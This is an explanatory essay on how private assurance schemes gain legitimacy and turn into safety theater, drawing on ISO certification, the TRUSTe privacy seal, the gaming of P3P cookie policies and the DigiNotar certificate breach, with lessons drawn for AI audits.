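# Private AI Assurance Standards: How They Gain Legitimacy and When They Become Safety Theater

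## What standards, audits and certificates are, and how they can fail

People who buy an AI system usually cannot check whether it is safe, and people who see a photograph online often cannot tell whether a camera or a model made it. Assurance means checking such things on their behalf. Companies, consortia and professional bodies write a set of requirements, called a private standard because it doesn't come from a government. Auditors then look for evidence that a product or its maker meets the standard, and the maker gets a document to show customers. This arrangement is much older than AI, and similar standards already cover timber, coffee and card payments.

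The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, argues in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that voluntary certification could help people navigate the AI market if it is rigorous and independent enough, but that requiring certification for every AI system would be impractical. A companion chapter, *AI System Evaluations* (2024), reports that some of the people NTIA consulted warned that audits can decay into box-ticking or into a service for the industry they are meant to check. Rigorous and empty certificates look the same in marketing material, so judging a certificate requires examining the work done before it was issued.

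### From the standard to the buyer

Suppose a British company that makes smoke alarms wants a certificate for ISO 9001, a widely used standard for quality management. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the standard but does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. The company has to find a certifier to issue the certificate, and ISO advises companies to evaluate several before choosing one. Most certifiers are commercial firms that compete for this work.

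The certifier sends an auditor, who reads the company's procedures, talks to staff and samples records to see whether people follow them. A colleague who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The auditor and the certifier belong to the same firm here, but in other schemes they are separate.

Accreditation is the process of checking the certifiers themselves. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses certifiers of management systems against another ISO standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. DNV, a large Norwegian certifier, says in its guide *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* that accreditors typically return every year and that a certifier can lose its accreditation. Accreditors also recognise one another's work, so a buyer in Brazil may trust a certificate issued under British accreditation. Since 1 January 2026 they have done this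 through a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which replaced two older ones and has members from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026).

Accreditation is optional for certifiers. ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves the decision to the certifier, and ISO advises companies that a certifier without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. So a buyer who sees a certificate cannot assume that anyone has examined the firm that issued it. The buyer has to check a public database or ask.

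ISO writes the ISO 9001 standard but leaves it to others to decide who may certify against it. In many private schemes, a single owner both writes the standard and picks the auditors or certifiers. That owner can quickly remove a careless auditor, but it may have a reason not to if its income grows with the number of certificates.

The buyer typically sees the certificate but not the auditor's findings. The alarm maker pays the certifier, the certifier pays the accreditor, and the buyer pays neither. If the certificate turns out to be wrong, ISO directs complaints first to the body that issued it and accepts no liability itself.

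### What the document covers

A certificate is one form of assurance. The cheapest form is self-declaration, in which the maker states that its product meets the standard and nobody else checks. In an attestation, an accountant examines the client's claims and signs an opinion on them. One example is SOC 2, a report on how a service company protects its customers' data. The report includes any exceptions the accountant found, and readers have to judge for themselves how much those matter. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. It distinguishes certification from testing, in which a laboratory determines some characteristic of a thing, and from inspection, the regular checking of a product such as a fire extinguisher.

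Those "specific requirements" can apply to a product or to the organisation that makes it. A laboratory that fills a room with smoke and times the alarm is testing a product. ISO 9001 is a management-system standard, which means it covers how the organisation runs its processes. The alarm maker can satisfy it with documented procedures, trained staff and well-kept complaint records, and the auditor doesn't have to test an alarm. Meeting the standard has some value, since a firm that tracks its faults will probably fix more of them. But it doesn't establish that the product is safe, so buyers have to judge that for themselves.

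The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a trade-union body, told NTIA that AI certifications generally establish only whether a developer followed a promised set of guidelines, typically ones that the developer or its industry wrote. The civil-liberties group CDT pointed out to NTIA that audits before release may miss how an AI system behaves once people use it in particular settings.

In the European Union, some standards also carry legal weight through the presumption of conformity. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, authorities treat its product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

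### Why anyone accepts a private standard

Outside cases like that one, a company can usually ignore a private standard without breaking the law. The scheme owner therefore needs legitimacy, which means that buyers, regulators and the public accept that the standard deserves to be followed. In *Managing Legitimacy*, a review of the sociology of organisations, Suchman (1995) distinguished three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest. For example, a software firm gets certified because a large customer will not sign a contract otherwise. Moral legitimacy rests on approval, as when people think a standard is right because its authors listened to those whom the product might hurt. Cognitive legitimacy exists when nobody questions the standard any more, and suppliers fill in the certificate box on a purchasing form as a matter of routine.

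That last kind is probably the most durable. It is also the most worrying if the aim is to prevent harm, because people who take a standard for granted no longer ask whether it works.

The audiences for a standard want different things from it. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non state global governance*, observed that civil society groups tend to prize accountability, participation, transparency and equity, while businesses may care more about efficiency and fairness in the marketplace. He concluded that no single mix of procedure, substance and performance produces legitimacy everywhere. Practical and performance criteria tend to dominate when the rules concern a small circle of firms and professionals, but legitimacy is harder to establish when the rules affect wider values such as health. A standard can therefore satisfy every corporate buyer and still fail to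 persuade the public, and both groups can have good reasons for their judgment.

Cashore (2002), in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance*, found that private forest certification schemes get reluctant companies to comply through the supply chain. If a retailer promises to stock only certified wood, its sawmills need certified logs, and the landowner must either change how he cuts or lose the sale. Cashore called this non-state market-driven governance, and he used the same three kinds of legitimacy to analyse how such schemes gain authority. Levin, Cashore and Koppell (2009), in *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development*, date the first of these schemes to 1993, in forestry, with coffee, fisheries and even aquarium species following. They also list four features that distinguish the schemes from looser corporate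 pledges: the pressure to comply comes from the market rather than state authority, the scheme has standing procedures for making and revising rules, it addresses a social or environmental problem, and somebody has to verify compliance.

In *Can non‐state global governance be legitimate?*, Bernstein and Cashore (2007) proposed that schemes of this type grow in three phases, which Levin and colleagues lay out. The first firms to join are those that already meet most of the rules or that campaigners have shamed or boycotted. To grow beyond this niche, the scheme has to attract firms for which compliance costs more, and those firms hold out until the owner relaxes the standard. If the owner refuses, the industry may set up a competing standard, as happened in forestry. Governments may then regulate, or the rival standards may keep diverging while firms look for a way to leave. In the best outcome,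 businesses and campaigners both come to treat the scheme as the proper place to settle their disputes, which Bernstein and Cashore call political legitimacy.

In the middle phase, the step that brings in most of the industry also weakens the rules, so membership can grow while the standard becomes less strict. In Bernstein and Cashore's framework, competing standards may later converge again through shared learning and public attention, but nothing guarantees it.

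Levin and colleagues describe another route, which avoids this contest. The Gold Standard, a certification programme for carbon projects, accepts only projects eligible under the Clean Development Mechanism, the part of the Kyoto climate treaty that lets rich countries earn credit for cutting emissions in poorer ones. It then checks the local environmental and social effects that the treaty's own process can overlook. A private standard built this way gains authority from a public one and fills a gap in it, without anyone having to renegotiate the treaty.

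### How accepted standards fail

This theory explains how standards gain acceptance, but an accepted standard may still fail to prevent harm. The most obvious threat is money. Certification capture occurs when a certifier's judgement shifts towards the interests of those it certifies, which can happen without bribery. Under an auditee-pays arrangement, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who fails many clients can expect to lose them to one who fails fewer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top grades to many securities that later collapsed. Auditors also have a reason to be strict, because they want to protect their reputations, but a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the rules on choosing and paying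 them changed.

Even an honest auditor can learn nothing useful if an organisation's official procedures differ from its daily practice. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt many formal structures that do little for their work because the surrounding society regards certain offices, programmes and procedures as the mark of a proper organisation. Adopting them gives an organisation legitimacy and improves its odds of survival, whether or not they do any good. When an official procedure clashes with the work, dropping it would reduce the organisation's legitimacy and following it to the letter would reduce its efficiency. The organisation therefore keeps the procedure on paper and lets daily practice differ from it, which is called decoupling.

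Close inspection would expose the gap, so inspection becomes ceremonial too. Meyer and Rowan's examples were hospitals that try to ignore data on cure rates and large defence contractors that may be paid for following agreed procedures even when the product is ineffective. They thought confidence and good faith may be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts out of an awkward arrangement, and they did not regard the people involved as frauds.

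Decoupling threatens some organisations more than others. Meyer and Rowan placed organisations on a scale, from those whose output outsiders can easily judge, which survive by being efficient, to those whose output is hard to appraise, which survive by looking right. They noted that customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit it in law, which is much harder to do with a high school graduate. An AI system's safety seems closer to the graduate than to the car, at least where there is no agreed test for it.

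The accounting scholar Michael Power raised a similar suspicion about auditing. In *The Audit Society*, he asked why audits had multiplied so rapidly in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, covering teaching, medicine, technology and the environment as well as accounts. He traced the growth to political demands for accountability and control. The "rituals of verification" in his subtitle consist largely of checking an organisation's own system of controls instead of the work those controls are for. Organisations respond by producing whatever an auditor can check. Critics wanted to know what sustains such effects and how they change over time. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, points to an answer that took him over twenty years to reach, a model in which the audit trail itself shapes the organisation that produces it.

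The security technologist Bruce Schneier uses the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. One of his examples in *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought a society needs to feel secure after an attack, but he objected that frightened people want to see something done, while the measures that work, such as intelligence and investigation, are largely invisible. He also criticised defences designed around the details of the last attack, because the next attacker can choose another method. An AI audit that tests only for failures already in the news has the same weakness.

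Safety theater, by extension, is assurance that raises confidence without lowering the chance of harm, even if no one intends to deceive. Goodman and Trehu (2023) use a narrower term, "audit-washing", for weak AI audit criteria that in effect misrepresent what a system is like or how risky it is. NTIA credits them with coining the term.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a market holds 1,000 products, of which 200 are unsafe, and every seller applies for a certificate. A careful audit passes 95% of the safe products and 30% of the unsafe ones, so it certifies 760 safe products and 60 unsafe ones. About 7% of certified products are unsafe, compared with 20% of the whole market, so a buyer who insists on the certificate cuts the risk of buying an unsafe product by almost two thirds.

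Suppose a lax audit still passes 95% of safe products but also passes 90% of unsafe ones. The certified group then contains 760 safe products and 180 unsafe ones, so 19% of it is unsafe, compared with 20% of all products. The certificate is therefore almost no evidence of safety. This can happen through capture, when an auditor sees the fault and ignores it, or through decoupling, when the auditor sees only the paperwork and the paperwork is fine.

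The example so far assumes that every seller applies. With a lax audit, the sellers most eager to apply may be those with the most to hide, since a trustworthy firm has other ways to persuade its customers. Economists call this adverse selection, and TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites, is an actual example. Suppose 60% of unsafe sellers apply but only 20% of safe ones do. They submit 120 unsafe products and 160 safe ones, and the lax audit certifies 108 of the unsafe products and 152 of the safe ones.

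| Audit and applicants | Safe products certified | Unsafe products certified | Unsafe share of certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful audit, all sellers apply | 760 | 60 | 7% |
| Lax audit, all sellers apply | 760 | 180 | 19% |
| Lax audit, 60% of unsafe and 20% of safe sellers apply | 152 | 108 | 42% |

About 42% of certified products are unsafe, compared with about 12% of uncertified ones (92 of 740), so buyers would do better to avoid certified products than to look for them.

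The arithmetic has a compact form. Write the mix of applicants as odds, unsafe to safe, and multiply by the ratio of the two pass rates:

odds among certified products = odds among applicants × (pass rate of unsafe ÷ pass rate of safe)

For the careful audit this gives 1/4 × 0.30/0.95, or about 0.08 unsafe products for each safe one, which is the 7% above. The lax audit's ratio is 0.90/0.95, so close to 1 that the mix of certified sellers is nearly the same as the mix of applicants. Given the same skewed applicants, even the careful audit would certify 36 unsafe products and 152 safe ones, which puts the unsafe share back at 19%. In practice, fewer unsafe sellers would probably apply to an audit they expected to fail.

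The example also assumes that the products don't change. A demanding audit may push sellers to repair their products, which would lower the one-in-five share and benefit even buyers who never look for a certificate. Neither effect shows up in the number of certificates issued or the share of applicants who pass. To measure them, someone has to examine the products again, independently of the first auditor, and compare the results.

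## TRUSTe seals and P3P, two web privacy schemes that failed

In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, surveyed more than 1,400 commercial websites. In its general sample, 92% collected personal data but only 14% disclosed anything about their practices. Landesberg and Mazzarella (1999) reported these figures to Congress in *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online*. The FTC asked for a law on children's data, which Congress passed in October 1998. It did not request one for adults, but gave Congress a model law to use if the industry failed to regulate itself.

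Companies that wanted to avoid a privacy law needed another way to reassure people. TRUSTe sold websites a seal to show visitors. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a format for privacy policies that browsers could process, so visitors wouldn't have to read them.

### How a site earned the TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe opened on 10 June 1997 as a nonprofit founded by CommerceNet, an industry consortium, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The original idea was to use three icons so that visitors could tell a good privacy policy from a bad one. According to Slashdot's *TRUSTe Decides Its Own Fate Today*, no site wanted to display the worst icon, and TRUSTe settled on a single badge.

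USA Today (2000) reported that in 1997 any site could display the TRUSTe seal if it posted a privacy policy and followed it. In principle, a site that sold its visitors' addresses could qualify if its policy said so. From December 1998, TRUSTe also required sites to meet standards for notice, choice, access and security.

A website chose TRUSTe and paid it a yearly fee. TRUSTe wrote the rules, examined the site and issued the seal. TRUSTe (2000) described the process in an application to the FTC. The site filled in a self-assessment sheet, and a TRUSTe representative worked with the company until its privacy statement matched the sheet and covered every required item. TRUSTe then reviewed the site periodically and "seeded" it by registering with invented details and tracking where they ended up. Users could complain through TRUSTe's Watchdog process. If TRUSTe suspected a violation, it could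 send in an outside auditor, and a site that refused to fix the problem could lose its seal.

TRUSTe's first review relied heavily on comparing two things the applicant had written, though the programme looked serious on paper. The tools that could reveal what a site did with its data came later, and TRUSTe decided how often to use them.

The FTC was nevertheless encouraged. The commissioners approved the 1999 report by three votes to one. In it, they called self-regulation the least intrusive and most efficient approach, but warned that the seals covered few sites and that it was too early to judge them. TRUSTe had just over 500 licensees at the time, and by September 2006 it counted 2,598 participating sites.

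### Edelman's test of the sealed sites

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million of the web's most popular sites.

Edelman wanted a judgment of each site that was independent of the certifiers, so he used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. He disclosed that he sat on its advisory board. The software entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware. It also tested for scams, security exploits, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if SiteAdvisor rated it badly, and he ran the same comparison for a rival seal, BBBOnLine.

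| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, as adverse selection predicts. The figures don't show how much of this difference came from which sites applied and how much from which ones TRUSTe approved. Untrustworthy sites may have been more eager to get the seal, but TRUSTe must also have approved many of them.

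Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, because TRUSTe's members may have run more complicated sites, which can fail automated tests in more ways. The association with the seal was weaker among these sites but still statistically significant.

TRUSTe (2006) criticized an early version of the study, arguing that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that FunWebProducts, one of four offenders Edelman had named, had never held a seal and was on the member list because of a database error. Neither objection overturns the finding that TRUSTe's members were more often untrustworthy. If SiteAdvisor was too harsh, it would have misjudged uncertified sites too, so its mistakes could explain the difference only if they fell mainly on TRUSTe's members. And more than half of the 50 untrustworthy sites would have to be listing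 errors to bring TRUSTe's rate down to the ordinary level.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe were measuring different things. TRUSTe's rules for websites did not restrict bundled spyware or email volume, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman replied that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. He is probably right, but then some of the blame belongs to the standard rather than to how TRUSTe checked compliance.

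TRUSTe also said that it turned away 12% of applicants on average, and that every site it certified had to change something first. If so, the seal may have improved some sites that remained worse than average. Edelman did not follow sites before and after certification, so his data can't rule this out.

Sites rarely lost the seal. Edelman found a report of only two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years, and Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) cites three terminations in the 2007 financial year. Users had sent 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and TRUSTe concluded that none required a member to change anything. In its defence, TRUSTe pointed to Gratis Internet, which it had publicly expelled before New York's attorney general sued the company. But TRUSTe had cleared Gratis in a 2004 investigation, and the lawsuit later revealed that Gratis had sold the details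 of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

Edelman argues that users kept trusting a worthless seal, and sites kept paying for it, because users learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were respectable companies that wanted to head off regulation, and later members could benefit from the reputation those companies had given the seal. Judged by their behaviour at the time of his study, none of the 28 sites on the January 1998 member list was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on the January 2006 list.

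### Why BBBOnLine did better

BBBOnLine belonged to the Council of Better Business Bureaus, an American network that handles complaints about local firms. It launched its privacy seal in March 1999. Like TRUSTe, it charged the sites it certified, with a top fee of $7,000 a year compared with TRUSTe's $7,999. So charging the certified sites can't by itself explain the two seals' different results.

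The checks before certification differed much more. A BBBOnLine applicant had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. Industry sources told Edelman that BBBOnLine's detailed evaluation accounted for its better result.

The evidence for BBBOnLine is weak, though. At the ordinary rate, about seven of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy. Edelman found three, but the difference is not statistically significant. He writes that the favourable result holds among sites with forms or downloads, but his table gives a negative coefficient for the seal there, also not significant. The safest conclusion is that BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's problem and may have done some good.

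The BBB's privacy seal programme also stayed small, with 631 certificates in total listed on its website. Applicants faced a backlog, and the bureau eventually closed the programme to newcomers. Its separate "reliability" seal had about 50,000 members, but the bureau scrutinised each one less, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than privacy seal holders.

### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

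TRUSTe's published rules required an annual review of every company displaying its seal. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), TRUSTe skipped that review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also objected that after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008, it kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies still used wording TRUSTe had written for them that described it as a nonprofit.

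Under a settlement the FTC announced in November 2014, TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each skipped review, and agreed to keep detailed records of its children's programme for ten years. It did not admit wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

TRUSTe (2014) responded that the lapse affected only clients on multi-year contracts and amounted to less than 10% of the reviews due in those years. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, wrote in a blog post quoted by SecurityWeek that TRUSTe had reviewed these clients when they renewed, and that over 90% of multi-year clients had signed for two years. Most of the skipped clients therefore probably went two years without a check instead of one, which broke TRUSTe's promise but was a smaller failure than it appears from the headline number.

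It is harder to say whether anyone was harmed. The FTC did not name the unchecked sites or estimate how many people used them. Consumer groups objected to both omissions in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Consumer, Privacy, Child Health Groups Challenge Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Settlement*, and also thought the payment far too low. The FTC (2015) approved the final order that March.

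In a later case that came closer to actual harm, New York's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan the children's pages of most or all of 32 customers for third-party trackers, according to the law firm Hunton (2017). The investigation began with Roblox and Hasbro, two former customers whose sites carried tracking that broke the children's privacy law. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that TRUSTe paid another $100,000.

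By then the EFF, one of TRUSTe's founders, had long since given up on it. The EFF called the experiment "in many ways a failure" (quoted by Galexia) and backed privacy legislation.

### P3P and the cookie filter

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, developed P3P. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist who helped design it, tells its history in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013). P3P's early proponents imagined browsers that would negotiate privacy with each website on the user's behalf. They dropped the negotiation because it was complicated and industry had little interest in it, and the W3C published a simpler standard in 2002.

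A site using P3P placed a full, machine-readable privacy policy at a standard location on its server. It could also send a short summary, called a compact policy, with each cookie, the small file a site leaves in a browser to recognise a visitor. The summary was a string of three- and four-letter codes called tokens. For instance, TEL means that the company may phone people to sell them things, and IND means that it may keep their data indefinitely. A valid summary normally had to cover what kinds of data the company collected, what it used the data for, who received it, how long the company kept it and whether users could see their own records.

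Microsoft gave sites a reason to adopt P3P compact policies by using them to filter cookies in Internet Explorer, starting with version 6. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) describes the browser's default setting, which counted a cookie as unsatisfactory if, according to its policy, it was used to collect identifiable information without giving users a choice. The browser rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they were unsatisfactory or had no compact policy. It kept unsatisfactory cookies from the site itself only until the end of the session.

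But the filter looked only for forbidden combinations of tokens. It ignored undefined tokens and didn't check whether required ones were missing. If an advertiser tracked identifiable people without offering a choice, the browser blocked its cookies when the advertiser declared this honestly or declared nothing, but accepted them when the advertiser sent a false declaration or gibberish.

People spotted this problem before the standard was final. In January 2002, Cranor (2002) objected on a W3C mailing list to a proposal for a compact policy that would pass the filter but include an extra token meaning, in effect, "just kidding". She warned that this violated the specification and that the FTC might well treat it as deception.

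### What sites declared

In August 2010, Leon and colleagues collected P3P compact policies from 33,139 sites and checked them automatically for invalid, missing and contradictory tokens. They found errors at 11,176 sites, or 34%. Internet Explorer's default setting would have accepted about 98% of the faulty policies. Amazon's site sent a single made-up token, AMZN, and Facebook's site had sent only the word HONK in 2009.

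Some errors were clearly typos, and six domains hosting many sites accounted for about 40% of the total, so the total overstates how many people were responsible. The error rate by domain was 24%. But Leon and colleagues concluded that most errors came from administrators who wanted to get past the filter and didn't much care whether the declaration was accurate. Only 10% of sites with faulty policies had published the full policy that the standard required, compared with 27% of the others.

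Administrators could copy a workaround from the web. Microsoft's support site recommended an incomplete three-token policy to fix a problem with framed pages, and 2,756 sites in the sample sent exactly that string. Another 4,360 sent a string that a blog post said would get a cookie past any privacy setting. That string was well formed, so the automated check did not flag it. When the researchers examined 30 of the sites using it by hand, they could find no readable privacy policy at half of them, and none of the policies they did find properly matched the declaration. The 34% found by the automated check is therefore a minimum.

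The W3C had already closed the P3P working group in 2006 because too few companies took part, and it never finished version 1.1. Firefox, Safari and Chrome never adopted the standard. The World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* describes a pattern in which industry sets up privacy schemes quickly and lets them fade once the threat of regulation recedes. P3P fits this pattern, but TRUSTe fits it less well, since 3,417 sites held its seals in July 2010.

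Of those sealed sites, 391 sent compact policies, and 134 of these policies (34%) contained errors. The error rate was the same in the whole sample, so TRUSTe was evidently not checking compact policies. TRUSTe fell short because it made too little use of its staff and procedures for examining sites. Under P3P, nobody had the job of examining sites. The W3C offered a tool that caught errors of form, Microsoft's filter accepted declarations without verifying them, and the FTC, which probably had the power to punish false declarations, had not brought a case over a machine-readable policy by 2010.

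Microsoft could have made its browser reject malformed policies. Leon and colleagues expected this to reduce the errors they had counted, but thought it might increase others that are harder to detect. Software can check whether a declaration is well formed and, for later kinds such as signed metadata on photographs, who signed it. Someone still has to examine what a site does with people's data to find out whether its privacy declaration is true, which is the work TRUSTe charged for.

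## Website certificates and the browsers that police their issuers

With P3P, browsers accepted whatever a website declared about its own conduct. They are much stricter about a narrower claim, that the computer answering for a bank's web address isn't an impostor's. A site backs this claim with a certificate, a small signed file. A swindler can get a valid certificate for any domain he owns, because it doesn't cover whether the people behind the site are honest.

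Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browser makers decide which authorities to accept. If the major browser makers drop an authority, it has very little left to sell to websites, and nobody had similar power over TRUSTe.

### How a browser checks a site

The site's operator generates two linked keys, a private one that stays on its server and a public one that anyone may see. The operator sends the public key to an authority and shows that it controls the domain, for example by answering an email sent to the domain's registered address. The authority then signs a file that ties the domain name to the public key until a certain date.

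When a visitor connects, the server presents this certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks the name and the date, then follows the signature back, often through an intermediate authority, to one on its trust list. If a check fails, the visitor sees a warning page. (Content Credentials, a consortium standard for the origin of media, uses a trust list modelled on this one.)

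The website pays the certificate authority, and the authority hires and pays its own auditor, so the money flows much as it did at TRUSTe. But visitors don't have to look for a seal or know what it means, because the browser checks the certificate for them.

The system's weakness is that any authority can sign for any domain. Even if Google buys its certificates from one authority, a browser will normally accept a certificate for google.com from any other authority it trusts. Arnbak and van Eijk (2012), in *Certificate Authority Collapse*, cite data suggesting that about 650 organisations in more than fifty jurisdictions had this power. If each had a hypothetical, independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.999^650, or about 48%. A website can't protect itself by paying for a careful authority, because an attacker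 will go to one with weaker security.

### DigiNotar's collapse in 2011

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. It sold website certificates and supplied certificates for Dutch government services. The security firm Fox-IT investigated its downfall, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed most of the intrusion.

An intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. The servers that signed certificates were in a heavily secured room, on a part of the network that nobody could reach directly from the internet. But the firewall allowed many exceptions, and the intruder tunnelled through other machines to reach the signing servers on 1 July. His first attempts to issue a certificate failed, but he succeeded on 10 July. Investigators identified 531 false certificates, though they could not be sure they had found them all.

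DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired an automated test that compared issued certificates with office records. It revoked those it could find and hired a security firm, and by the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem. It did not tell the browser makers, and it had missed a certificate covering Google's sites, including Gmail.

In August somebody used that certificate against people in Iran. The attacker probably corrupted the servers that translate site names into network addresses, so people trying to reach Google reached the attacker's machines instead. The certificate was valid, so their browsers showed no warning. The attacker could then read their traffic or collect their passwords.

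Many browsers checked with DigiNotar's server whether the Google certificate was still valid, which left a record of the attack. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted requests from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. They treat this count as a very rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers did not make this check.

The attack came to light on 28 August because a Gmail user in Iran posted a Chrome warning on a Google support forum. Chrome had blocked his connection using an extra check that Google had built into the browser for its own sites. If the attacker had chosen a site without this protection, the attack might have gone on much longer.

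Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar from Firefox altogether: the company had kept quiet about the breach for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. The intruder had compromised all eight signing servers and tampered with the logs stored on them, so blocking only the known certificates would not have been enough. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, and most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar then did the same. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

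### The audits DigiNotar had passed

PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) had certified DigiNotar's management system for issuing certificates less than eight months before the break-in. The certification was valid for three years, subject to yearly surveillance audits, and covered two European standards for certificate authorities.

Yet the investigators found unpatched software, poor logging and no antivirus protection, as Arnbak and van Eijk recount. All the signing servers were in one Windows domain with a weak administrator password. The physical security, however, was expensive and in good order.

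In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, posted to a Mozilla mailing list, Schultze (2011) asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting PricewaterhouseCoopers' audits. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson replied "TBD". Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, suggested that the audit criteria might have omitted the relevant faults, DigiNotar might have hidden them, or the auditor might have done a bad job. Nobody on the list could tell which, because only short statements of the audit results were public. The first explanation has some merit, because the auditors were certifying a management system and not trying to break in. Still, a careful auditor should have noticed the missing antivirus software.

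In an earlier PricewaterhouseCoopers report on DigiNotar, de Bruijn (2008) warned that errors or fraud might go undetected and that later changes could undermine the conclusions. A browser has no way to act on such reservations, because it either trusts a certificate authority or doesn't.

Lucas Adamski proposed on the same list that Mozilla suspend an auditor for six months if a client that had passed its audit was later breached, for a year after a second such breach, and for life after a third. In 2016, Mozilla stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed serious faults at WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority that had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an obsolete signing method.

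### Common rules and yearly audits

Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body. Its baseline requirements, which took effect on 1 July 2012, specify how an authority must check that an applicant controls a domain, what a certificate must contain and how quickly the authority must revoke a faulty one. The Forum had circulated a draft before the DigiNotar breach, so the breach did not produce the rules, but it made them harder to resist.

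A new rule in the Forum needs the votes of two thirds of the authorities and a majority of the browser makers, so the authorities can block it. In 2019 most authorities voted against cutting the maximum life of a certificate to about 13 months. Apple imposed the limit in Safari the following year, and the authorities complied. In Bernstein and Cashore's account of private schemes, an owner often has to relax its rules to bring in the rest of the industry. Browser makers can avoid this because the authorities need access to the browsers' users.

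Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires authorities to follow the baseline requirements and undergo a full audit at least once a year, with no gaps between audit periods. Google can order extra audits. Authorities must also report every incident in a public forum, even if they consider it minor, and explain what went wrong. They still hire their own auditors, but outsiders now have other evidence to compare with the auditor's opinion.

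### Certificate Transparency

The most useful of this evidence comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google engineers designed after the DigiNotar breach. Before it existed, domain owners had no reliable way to find out that a certificate authority had issued a certificate for their domain.

An authority prepares a "precertificate", which has the contents of the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The authority sends this to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the entry to its public record, typically within a day. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate. Chrome has required them for all newly issued public certificates since 2018, and it shows a warning if they are missing.

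Outsiders also need to know that the log keeps its promise and doesn't delete entries later. For this the log uses a hash function, H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The log fingerprints each certificate, then fingerprints the results in pairs until one value remains. For four certificates a, b, c and d, leaving out some technical markers, that value is:

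root = H( H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)) )

The log's operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies only H(d) and H(H(a), H(b)). Anyone who has c can then compute the root and check whether it matches the published one. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so about thirty are enough for a billion certificates. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

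Monitoring services read the logs and alert owners when a certificate for their domain appears. Under this system, if DigiNotar's intruder had logged the false Google certificate, Google could have spotted it within about a day, rather than seven weeks after the first false certificates were issued. If he had not logged it, an up-to-date Chrome would have rejected it.

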